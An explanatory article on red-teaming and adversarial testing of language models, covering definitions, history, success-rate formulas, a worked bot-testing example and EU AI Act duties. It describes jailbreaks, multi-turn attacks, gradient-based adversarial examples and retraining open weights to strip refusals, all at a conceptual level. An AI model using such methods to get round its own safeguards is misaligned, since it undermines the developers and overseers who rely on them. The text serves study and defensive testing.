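# Manual and Automated Red-Teaming of Language Models

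## What happens when a language model is red-teamed?

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful outputs, so that the people responsible for it can count the failures and fix them. These outputs might include insults, a stranger's phone number or instructions for making a weapon. Testers act as adversaries and search for inputs that make the model fail, whereas an ordinary quality check looks at how it handles typical questions. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early account from the AI company Anthropic, defines the practice as probing a model for harmful outputs, by hand or with software, and then updating it to avoid them. Other definitions include only the search.

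### Inputs, outputs and chance

A language model is a computer program that takes in text (the prompt) and returns more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes new probabilities with that token included. A setting called the temperature controls how random the sampling is. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

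The same prompt can produce a different reply each time, in practice even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model gave 80 different replies when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The replies differ because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

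A model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, once at each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random picks). Another language model labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew more than one label. These percentages may not carry over to the leading commercial models, which are far larger, and many of the requests with mixed labels were for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether a full answer does harm. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will also fail. Ganguli and colleagues made use of this variation by showing testers two replies at every turn and asking them to choose the more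 harmful one, which gave them two chances per turn to catch a failure.

### How developers try to prevent harmful replies

After its first stage of training, on enormous amounts of text, a language model mostly just continues whatever text it receives. Developers teach it to refuse harmful requests in a second stage. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training a model towards outputs that human annotators rate well. If the annotators prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe, the model learns to refuse. Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they construct inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. For this they need specific examples of failure, and red-teaming is one way to get them. New failures keep appearing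 because attackers keep devising attacks that the last round of training did not cover.

Other protections sit outside the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines the model GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A company can also build a system, such as a customer-service chatbot, on another company's model. The added components often include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The word "safeguard" covers protections both inside the model and around it. According to an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), developers now start with refusal training, then add filters to the finished product and monitor it after release, so that a later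 layer may catch what an earlier one misses.

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do something its training or safeguards should prevent. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, covers widely accessible jailbreaks related to offensive hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several leading models fell short of what FAR.AI considers a minimal standard, even though developers have put more effort into safeguards against bioweapons and hacking than into any others.

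### The parts of an exercise

Every red-teaming exercise has a target, which is the model or system under test, including its settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these settings, including the temperature, the maximum length of a reply and the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Changing any of them can change the replies. Testing the bare model can also give different results from testing the finished product, because a product may have a filter that blocks replies the model would otherwise give.

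The attacker is the person or program that writes the inputs. Someone also has to decide beforehand which outcomes are forbidden. It is easy to specify that a reply must not contain a customer's account number, but hard to specify what makes a reply harmful. Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define harm because they considered the concept complex and subjective, and they let their testers decide what counted as harmful.

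The judge is the person, classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or language model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. They found classifiers in 39, language models acting as judges in 35, simple searches for stock refusal phrases in 14, and human annotators in 13, often in combination. Any of these judges is a stand-in for an ideal expert. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criteria, as that expert would apply them, from the judge that applies them in practice, often quite imperfectly.

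The last step is to record the inputs, the replies, the verdicts, and the exact model and settings behind each. Leaving these out can spoil a result. *ACEA* (2026) presents a platform that pits an AI attacker against AI defences, with separate models as target and judge so that no model grades its own side. The platform did not record which model served as each target, so the researchers had to work this out afterwards by comparing a log of model calls with when each test ran.

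### The task in symbols

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, stated the task formally. Let x be an input, y an output, and p(y|x) the probability that the target replies with y when it receives x. Let r(x, y) be the judge's verdict, which in the simplest case is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for any other. The task is to find inputs x such that

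y ~ p(y|x) and r(x, y) = 1,

where the symbol ~ means that y is a random draw from the target's possible replies. The judge r can be a classifier trained to recognise offensive text, or a few lines of code that check for a social security number. Perez and colleagues also wanted the inputs to be varied and to read as natural language, so that they would represent failures that real users might meet.

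Because y is random, an input does not simply work or fail. It has a probability of producing a harmful reply, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that the judge would mark as harmful:

q(x) = Σ p(y|x) r(x, y), summed over all y.

Suppose that q(x) is 1%. A tester who tries the input once will almost certainly see no failure, but one who samples 100 independent responses has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of seeing at least one.

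The usual summary of an exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. For n attempts it is

(1/n) × Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over attempts i = 1 to n.

Some studies count goals instead of attempts, and treat a goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is one reason success rates from different studies are often not comparable.

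### Kinds of attack

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on AI partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. An attacker with black-box access sees only the target's inputs and outputs, as a customer of a commercial chatbot does. An attacker with white-box access also sees the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would shift the output. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access to it and can also retrain it to remove its refusals. The formal statement above requires only black-box access, because the attacker only needs to send x and read y.

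A single-turn attack is one message, while a multi-turn attack is a conversation in which the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. For a multi-turn attack, x stands for the whole conversation so far. Ganguli and colleagues asked their testers for conversations of about four turns, and most had between one and four.

In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks and respond to the replies. Ganguli and colleagues gathered 38,961 attacks this way from 324 paid workers. In automated red-teaming, software, usually another language model, generates and revises the attacks. Perez and colleagues had one model write questions, passed them to the target model, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker model that takes a goal in plain language and writes attacks for it, even if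 the goal was absent from its training.

### A worked example

Suppose an electricity supplier builds a customer-service bot on a model it rents from an AI developer. The bot can look up customer records to answer questions about bills, but it must never reveal an account number. The supplier asks its own staff to test the bot before launch.

The target is the whole bot, made up of the rented model, the supplier's system prompt and the connection to the records. The attackers are the staff, who have black-box access because they type into the same chat window that customers will use. The one forbidden outcome is a reply that contains a real customer's account number. The judge has two stages. A filter flags any reply with a string of digits of the right length, and a person then checks the flagged replies. The record holds every conversation, with the date, the model version and the system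 prompt in use.

The staff make 200 attempts, and the filter flags 6 replies. A checker finds that one contains a meter's serial number and another contains a made-up number that belongs to no customer. The other 4 contain real account numbers, so the attack success rate is 4 out of 200, or 2%. Using the filter alone, the supplier would have reported 3%. The filter can also miss account numbers, for instance when the bot spells one out in words, so it helps if the checker also reads a sample of the 194 unflagged replies.

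The 2% is the success rate for these testers and these attempts. It does not predict how often the bot will leak a number in ordinary chats, because ordinary customers are not trying to extract one. It is also not very precise. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the statistical warning that small evaluations yield wide intervals, and for 4 successes in 200 independent attempts, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. The precision hardly matters for this decision, because the rule was "never" and the supplier has four breaches of it.

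The supplier delays the launch and reads the four conversations for a common cause. Perez and colleagues suggest repairing a chatbot by removing offending examples from the training data, rewriting the prompt, and blocking particular phrases. The supplier does not control the training data, but it can report the failures to the developer. It can also rewrite its system prompt and add the digit filter to the live product, so that the filter stops a reply before the customer sees it. The most dependable repair is probably to change the connection to the records so that the model receives only the last four digits of an account number and has no full number to reveal.

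The staff then test again. They run each of the four successful conversations many times, because one clean reply could be luck. They repeat the other 196 attempts, since a new system prompt may have made the bot vulnerable to some of them, and write new attacks with the repairs in mind. They also ask the bot routine billing questions to check that it still answers them.

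## How is red-teaming defined?

The electricity supplier's test would count as red-teaming under almost any definition. Its staff set out to make the bot fail, attacked the finished product, and knew which outcome they were looking for, and the supplier fixed the problems they found. Many exercises called red-teaming lack one or more of these features, and published definitions differ on which of them matter. Much of this variation exists because the term had a narrower meaning before AI developers borrowed it.

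### From war games to computer security

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. The name comes from US military exercises in the 1960s, during the Cold War, in which a "red team" modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" represented the United States. The red team had to think like the opponent so that planners could find weaknesses before a real opponent exploited them.

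Computer security specialists adopted the term. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a red team as security experts or members of an organisation who plan and carry out attacks on that organisation's own systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. A blue team may respond to the attacks. The red team typically begins by learning what it can about the organisation's staff and computers. It then gets into one machine, perhaps by tricking an employee into giving up a password, searches that machine for more passwords, and uses them to reach others. The defenders often have no warning, so the exercise also tests whether they notice the attack. Afterwards, the red team reports how it got in.

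In this setting, the adversary and the goal are both fairly definite. The team imitates an intruder and either reaches its target, such as a payroll database, or does not. Feffer and colleagues cite two security researchers, Wood and Duggan, who insisted in 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses.

### The first AI red teams

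*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also proposed red-teaming AI itself. It suggested exercises like the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, but with a wider range of attacks. It left open what skills a person needs to undermine an AI system, and how much they overlap with the skills needed to build one.

Some large technology companies have had AI red teams since 2019, according to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022). The article describes how Amanda Minnich attacked a Microsoft partner's machine-learning system with one block of code and no other details about it. She tried to confuse the system with a single image, then several, and finally a looped sequence of images. This was still close to the security practice, since she was trying to get past a system rather than judge its conversation.

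In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) made a more general case for red teams. They were concerned that outsiders could not check AI developers' claims about safety, and that developers often failed to foresee the risks of their own systems. They argued that a red team could help with both problems, because people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker, and an effective red team gives outsiders some reason to trust a developer. The report recommended that organisations developing AI run red-teaming exercises and share their tools and best practices. It also raised the idea of a professional community of red-teamers drawn from many organisations, but warned that this might make everyone's tests too similar and so create a false sense of security.

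Brundage and colleagues defined a red team exercise as "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system. It is often the work of dedicated teams that try to "adopt an attacker's mindset and methods". They mention language models only in a footnote about developers who had compared notes on their models' risks in 2019.

By 2022, when Perez et al. and Ganguli et al. published their work, red-teaming a language model mostly meant sending it prompts in the hope of a harmful reply, and no longer required breaking into anything. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in an event co-hosted by the White House. Their challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually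 Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider this more like stress-testing software than red-teaming in cybersecurity. It also notes that a focus on prompts leaves out model theft, poisoned training data, and all AI systems that do not take instructions in ordinary language.

### Six definitions compared

The definition from Ganguli and colleagues, which includes the repair as well as the search, has testers "adversarially probe a language model".

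*What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, gives red-teaming a broader target. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. It defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The rest of the document extends the search to data, infrastructure and applications. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google study of manual red-teaming, adopted this definition and called red-teaming "an umbrella term" for any method of adversarially probing a system to understand how it might fail.

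In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red-teaming eight times. The order's definition, which Feffer and colleagues quote in full, describes red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to the order, "dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods" most often do this testing, and the flaws they look for include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The wording is close enough to that of Brundage and colleagues that the drafters probably drew on theirs, directly or through a later text.

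President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the first sentence of its definition remains in official use. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in NIST's online glossary repeats only that sentence, leaving out the red teams, the adversarial methods and the list of flaws.

OWASP, a software security foundation, describes its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) as guidance for evaluating "the security, safety, and robustness of generative AI systems". The method has eight phases, most of them familiar from red-teaming computer networks: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping (working out where an attacker could get in), exploitation, persistence (keeping the access gained), impact assessment, reporting and remediation.

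*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest definition, "adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms". Its introduction later describes red-teaming as an approach to "surface and remedy" harms, so it is not quite clear whether red-teaming includes fixing the harms it finds.

| Definition | Must the tester act as an adversary? | Model or whole system? | Do harms to ordinary users count? | Must exploration be open-ended? | Is fixing the failure included? |
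|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Language model | Yes, if the output is harmful | No | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023, as adopted by Weidinger and colleagues | Not in the definition itself; Weidinger and colleagues add adversarial intent | Systems and products | Yes; Weidinger and colleagues include innocent-looking use | No | Not in the definition; the Forum describes fixing and retesting as part of the process |
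| US executive order, 2023 (since revoked) | Usually | System | Yes, for example discriminatory outputs | No | No |
| NIST glossary | Not mentioned | System | Not specified | No | No |
| OWASP, 2026 | Implied by phases such as exploitation | Models, applications and agents | Implied by "safety" | No; the phases are set | Yes |
| Feffer and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Generative AI systems | Yes, as harms | No | Unclear |

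People disagree less than they seem to about the role of adversaries in red-teaming. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) summarises a December 2024 workshop whose participants generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods. A footnote records a dissenting view that safety testing is now also called red-teaming and does not always involve imitating an adversary. Weidinger and colleagues address this by treating the tester's intent as what makes a test adversarial. By that standard, a tester who poses as a worried parent and asks an ordinary medical question is red-teaming, even without imitating a criminal, if she chose the question because she expects the model to get it dangerously wrong.

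The choice of definition also affects whether harms to ordinary users count. In computer security the danger comes from an attacker, whereas a chatbot can harm someone who uses it in good faith. All the broader definitions seem to allow for such cases, but they do not specify who decides what counts as a harm. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, treats this as a question about whose interests red-teaming protects. It proposes going beyond tests of systems that developers have already built.

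The choice between model and system has more practical consequences. Before Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, more than 20 of its specialists probed the model without any added protections. In a second round, more than 50 specialists attacked the application with its protections in place and found risks that were not on the list from the first round, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI told NIST that it tests ChatGPT again when the product's interface changes, even if the underlying model stays the same. A definition limited to the model would exclude tests of the whole application, although these may be closer to what users will encounter.

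*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too much on models and neglects how they behave inside applications and affect people. It also comes closest to requiring that red-teaming be open-ended. It says software could do much of the testing now called red-teaming, while true red-teaming requires "an alchemist mindset" that goes beyond technical methods. None of the six definitions goes that far, and three use the word "structured". But a structured exercise can still leave room for exploration. Microsoft's first round on GPT-4 was deliberately open-ended, to find as many kinds of failure as possible, and its weekly sessions on Bing Chat were more targeted.

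CSET disagrees with Ganguli and colleagues about whether red-teaming includes repair, and holds that it "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it". One good reason to separate measurement from repair is that outsiders usually cannot change the model they attack. If the definition included repair, the people at DEF CON could not have red-teamed anything by themselves.

### One afternoon, two verdicts

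Suppose five employees of a software company spend an afternoon typing hostile prompts into another company's chatbot. They have no list of forbidden outcomes and no plan for who will try what. They get two insulting replies, show each other the screenshots and go home.

This is red-teaming under the short definition from Feffer and colleagues in 2026, because the employees adversarially probed a generative AI system and exposed harms. It doesn't meet the definition from Ganguli and colleagues, because nobody updated the model. If an employee later sends the screenshots to the chatbot's developer, and the developer retrains the model, the afternoon becomes red-teaming weeks after it ended, even though the testers did no more testing. That seems odd, and it is another reason to treat repair as something that should follow red-teaming rather than as part of its definition.

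Under NIST's wording, the answer is less certain because it depends on how much planning makes an effort "structured". The DEF CON event would qualify because it had set challenges, but an afternoon without a plan probably would not. Neither would qualify by the standards of computer security, since nobody tried to break into a system as a real intruder might.

If the employees' company went on to use the chatbot, it could truthfully announce that staff had red-teamed it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that companies often advertise new AI products as red-teamed before release, and that this reassures the public, governments and investors. Readers may imagine months of expert work, since the term doesn't specify who did the testing or how long it took.

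### What reported exercises have in common

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues investigated what people who reported red-teaming had actually done. They gathered public accounts of six exercises, which targeted Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON. For each exercise, they asked what the target was, what risks the testers looked for, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what became of the findings.

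The answers had little in common. Some testers looked for specific national security risks, and others for anything "harmful". Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to decide what to test next. Some attackers were chosen experts, some were crowdworkers or conference attendees, and some were language models. Crowdworkers and attendees spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but two of the companies reported red-teaming for six or seven months before release. Most testers had the same access as an ordinary customer, though some experts tested versions without safety protections.

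These choices affected what the testers found. Those with little time tended to return to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested. Specific examples of harmful behaviour became public in only half of the exercises, and Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. All six exercises found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

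The same paper surveys 104 research papers and finds a similar spread. By the authors' count, 69 papers dealt with risks on which people disagree, such as hate speech, and 19 with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private information. Another 14 covered both and 2 neither. The methods were just as varied:

- In 20 papers, people did the attacking and judging by hand.
- In 42, AI helped, for example by writing prompts or checking replies.
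- In 14, an algorithm kept altering a prompt until something went wrong.
- In 28, the researchers aimed at one particular weak point, such as a model's poor grasp of less widely spoken languages.

Researchers also made very different assumptions about what an attacker could do. Some assumed the attacker could only send prompts, while others assumed the attacker could tamper with the training data.

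Some of this variety comes from how the survey was done. Feffer and colleagues searched for papers on jailbreaks as well as red-teaming, because the techniques are similar in spirit, so some of the papers they counted may not have used the term "red-teaming". The six exercises are a small sample, and the companies may have done more than they published. Even so, the six were among the best-known exercises of their time, and it is hard to find anything they all share beyond a person or program trying to make a model behave badly. Even that barely describes Microsoft's first experiments with GPT-4, which Feffer and colleagues judged to be more about learning what the model could do.

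Their conclusion is harsher than their findings require. They accept red-teaming as a valuable "big-tent idea", but argue that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater", meaning a show of security that provides little protection. They mainly criticise how companies and governments talk about red-teaming. They report that in all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

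Red-teaming exercises still vary. For their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 works, 38 on manual red-teaming and 190 on automated methods, and compared the instructions given to attackers. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and some included detailed definitions of harm while others included none. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore use instructions with almost nothing in common. This matters because instructions affected how often attacks succeeded in the paper's own experiment.

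### Whether to tighten the definition

Many organisations would like a stricter definition. When NIST asked for comments on its duties under the 2023 order, companies and civil society groups complained that the order's wording was vague. Google objected that people often use the term "as a catch-all" for many kinds of safety testing, which it called confusing and possibly counterproductive. CSET argues that a law that requires red-teaming without defining it leaves each company to decide what it has to do.

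*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for returning to the security meaning and treating AI red-teaming as a specialised form of cyber red-teaming. Security teams would gain expertise in AI, and AI teams would gain mature tools and methods. AI teams would also test the ordinary software around a model as well as the model itself, which would help address the neglect of whole systems. The security definition is less suited to failures that involve no intruder, such as a chatbot repeating a stereotype in reply to an innocent question.

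There is also a case for leaving the definition loose. CSET expects some ambiguity while the practice is developing, and points out that testers have different purposes. A company may worry about false statements and banned content, while a national security agency worries about weapons, and a definition that suited one might exclude the other's work. A strict definition can also go out of date. The 2022 definition from Ganguli and colleagues, which refers to a language model's harmful outputs, fitted the chatbots of the time but fits AI agents less well, because an agent can do damage by deleting files or sending money without writing anything offensive. OWASP's manual now covers agents, and the executive order's looser wording would have covered them from the start.

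The loose definition seems tolerable among researchers who publish their methods, since readers can see what they did. It works badly in a law or a product announcement, which may use the word without describing the testing. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to answer about every exercise, which doesn't require an agreed definition. The questions include which version of the model the testers attacked, what threat they had in mind, who they were, what access and time they had, who will see the results, and who is responsible for repairs. A regulator could ask for the same details and rely less on the term "red-teaming".

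ISO/IEC is preparing an international definition of red-teaming in *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. This planned technical specification is meant to cover terminology, methods for planning and running an assessment, and procedures for reporting the findings. It is intended for all types of AI system. The project began in April 2025, and the German standards institute DIN still listed it as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence* in August 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, a companion document on systems that generate text, is meant to build on Part 7 and was still a draft in June 2026.

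## Why are red-teaming and adversarial testing treated as the same thing?

Many people use the terms "red-teaming" and "adversarial testing" interchangeably because, for a chatbot, both usually mean writing prompts to try to make the model fail. However, the terms come from different fields, and each covers some work that the other does not. The difference matters because EU law now requires adversarial testing by name and mentions red-teaming only as an example of it.

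### The terms in law, company documents and research

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable on the market, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 does not mention red-teaming, but Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, requires providers to describe, where applicable, their measures for "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)".

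The "e.g." makes red-teaming one kind of adversarial testing, so a provider could in principle meet the duty with another kind. The Act defines neither term. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, adds that providers should evaluate a model before it first goes on the market, and that testers may be internal staff or independent outsiders.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not penalise violations during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.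 Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists only rules for high-risk AI systems among the delays.

A provider can use a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing as examples of model evaluation methods, which agrees with the annex. Digital Policy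 Alert's summary of the code, *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, lists red-teaming and adversarial testing side by side, as if they were separate methods.

Developers have acknowledged using the terms loosely. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, which covers the model's risks and testing, described how outside experts had adversarially tested the model. OpenAI wrote that it "informally" called this work "red teaming", and took its definition from the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues.

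Researchers disagree about which term is broader. CSET describes deliberate attempts to get around a model's defences as "a form of adversarial testing", as does the EU's annex. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, instead treats red-teaming as the broader activity, which combines adversarial testing for cyber vulnerabilities with audits for discrimination and checks for harmful content.

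### Adversarial testing before chatbots

Adversarial testing grew out of research on how to make machine-learning systems fail. An early example, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004), treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it.

About a decade later, attention moved to neural networks that recognise images. Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would see no difference. They called these altered pictures adversarial examples. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to picture x, the attacker wants a change δ such that

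f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with no pixel changed by more than ε,

where ε is a small number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to find one:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here J measures the network's error on a picture whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase that error. The attacker then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. In the paper's best-known example, a network labeled the original picture a panda with 58% confidence and the altered one a gibbon with 99% confidence.

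This method requires white-box access and the ability to change a pixel by a tiny amount. Text has no equivalent, because swapping a single word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by adding text. They studied programs that read a paragraph and answer a question about it. Their software altered the names, numbers and key words in the question, invented a false answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and false answer into a new sentence. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the researchers put the sentence at the end of the paragraph.

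One question was which quarterback had played in a certain Super Bowl at age 38. A program answered correctly until an irrelevant sentence was added about a different quarterback in a made-up championship. It then named the wrong man. Across sixteen published programs, the average score fell from 75% to 36%.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to attack a classifier that flagged offensive messages. The workers tried to write messages that they found offensive but that the classifier would pass as safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the successful messages and had the workers try again, for three rounds. Workers got past it by swearing less and relying more on figurative language and on knowledge that the classifier lacked.

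In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to chatbots. Crowdworkers talked with a bot and tried to get offensive replies from it. The researchers used the conversations to train safety classifiers and to test later bots.

### How the two vocabularies met

The exercise that Xu and colleagues ran in 2021 closely resembles the one that Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022. In both, paid workers chatted with a model and tried to make it misbehave, and the researchers used the results to make models safer. Xu and colleagues called this adversarial dialogue, while Ganguli and colleagues called it red-teaming.

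The two lines of work are also directly linked. Perez and colleagues, whose 2022 paper had "Red Teaming" in its title, used conversations from Xu and colleagues to train the classifier that judged whether the target's replies were offensive. AI researchers had already begun borrowing terms from security. "Build it, break it, fix it" was the name of a secure-programming contest before Dinan and colleagues used it for chatbots, and a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues urged AI developers to set up red teams.

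The new name spread quickly. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew about red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The DEF CON event took place less than a year later.

### Why the terms merged

The best explanation is that red-teamers and adversarial testers were already doing the same thing. Perez and colleagues describe an attacker looking for an input x that makes the judge's verdict r(x, y) equal 1, and this description covers both kinds of work. It describes red-teaming if r is 1 whenever the output is harmful, and the experiment by Jia and Liang if r is 1 whenever the answer is wrong and x must be the original paragraph with one irrelevant sentence added. The main difference is that a reading test has a known correct answer, whereas someone has to decide what makes a reply harmful.

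Both groups also measured success by the share of attacks that worked. This measure is less natural in computer security, where a red team reports whether and how it reached its goal. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* repeats a criticism that jailbreak research has focused on small gains in attack success rate rather than on the harm that would follow. This focus suggests that AI red-teaming inherited much from machine learning. But it doesn't show that the shared measure caused the names to merge. The measure may only have made the difference between the two practices easier to overlook.

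Chat access probably also helped spread the practice of treating the two as the same. Most people have only black-box access to a commercial model, through its chat window. CSET calls experimenting with prompts "an accessible, attention-grabbing way" for such users to explore what a system can do. Someone who can attack a system only with prompts has little reason to distinguish between red-teaming it and testing it with adversarial inputs. But easy access doesn't explain how the practice began, because the papers by Perez and Ganguli both appeared before ChatGPT.

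The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, when the usage was already common, so its drafters probably followed existing practice. But the Act now gives companies a reason to keep treating the terms as the same. For example, *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm CMS for companies interested in red-teaming, says the Act may require them to carry out and document adversarial testing. Compliance departments that read such advice will tend to budget for one activity and file the results under both names.

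### Where they come apart

Some adversarial testing involves no harmful output. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They searched each review for the most damaging single-character typo, and found that one such typo per review could cut the program's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The test was adversarial because they chose the typos to make the program fail; random typos would have made it an ordinary robustness test. The worst possible result was a mislabelled film review, so the definition from Ganguli and colleagues, which requires harmful outputs, would exclude this test. NIST's definition, which mentions only flaws and vulnerabilities, might include it.

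Some red-teaming never involves sending the model an input. Suppose a developer hires a security team to find out whether an outsider could steal an unreleased model. A team member tricks an engineer into giving up a password, logs in with it, and copies the file that holds the weights. This is red-teaming in the older, security sense, and the model doesn't need to be running for the team to do it.

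The EU's code of practice also uses the term in this sense. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code calls for frequent red-teaming to check a provider's network and physical access controls. This work relates to the part of Article 55 that requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 separately requires adversarial testing, so a provider that red-teamed only its access controls could report a great deal of red-teaming without having done any of that testing.

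### Is prompting a chatbot really red-teaming?

Some security specialists would go further and deny that prompting a chatbot is red-teaming. The experts CSET cites compare it to stress testing, in which engineers push software towards its limits to see where it breaks. A stress test doesn't need an imagined opponent. For example, an engineer who floods a website with requests learns how much traffic it can take, whether that traffic would come from criminals or customers.

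This comparison fits some of what happened at DEF CON. A participant who coaxed a model into getting a maths problem wrong had found one of its limits, but it is hard to say which real adversary would want that result. The comparison fits less well when a tester tries to get weapon instructions from a model that refuses to give them. That case has a plausible adversary, and the tester has to consider what that person knows and would try next.

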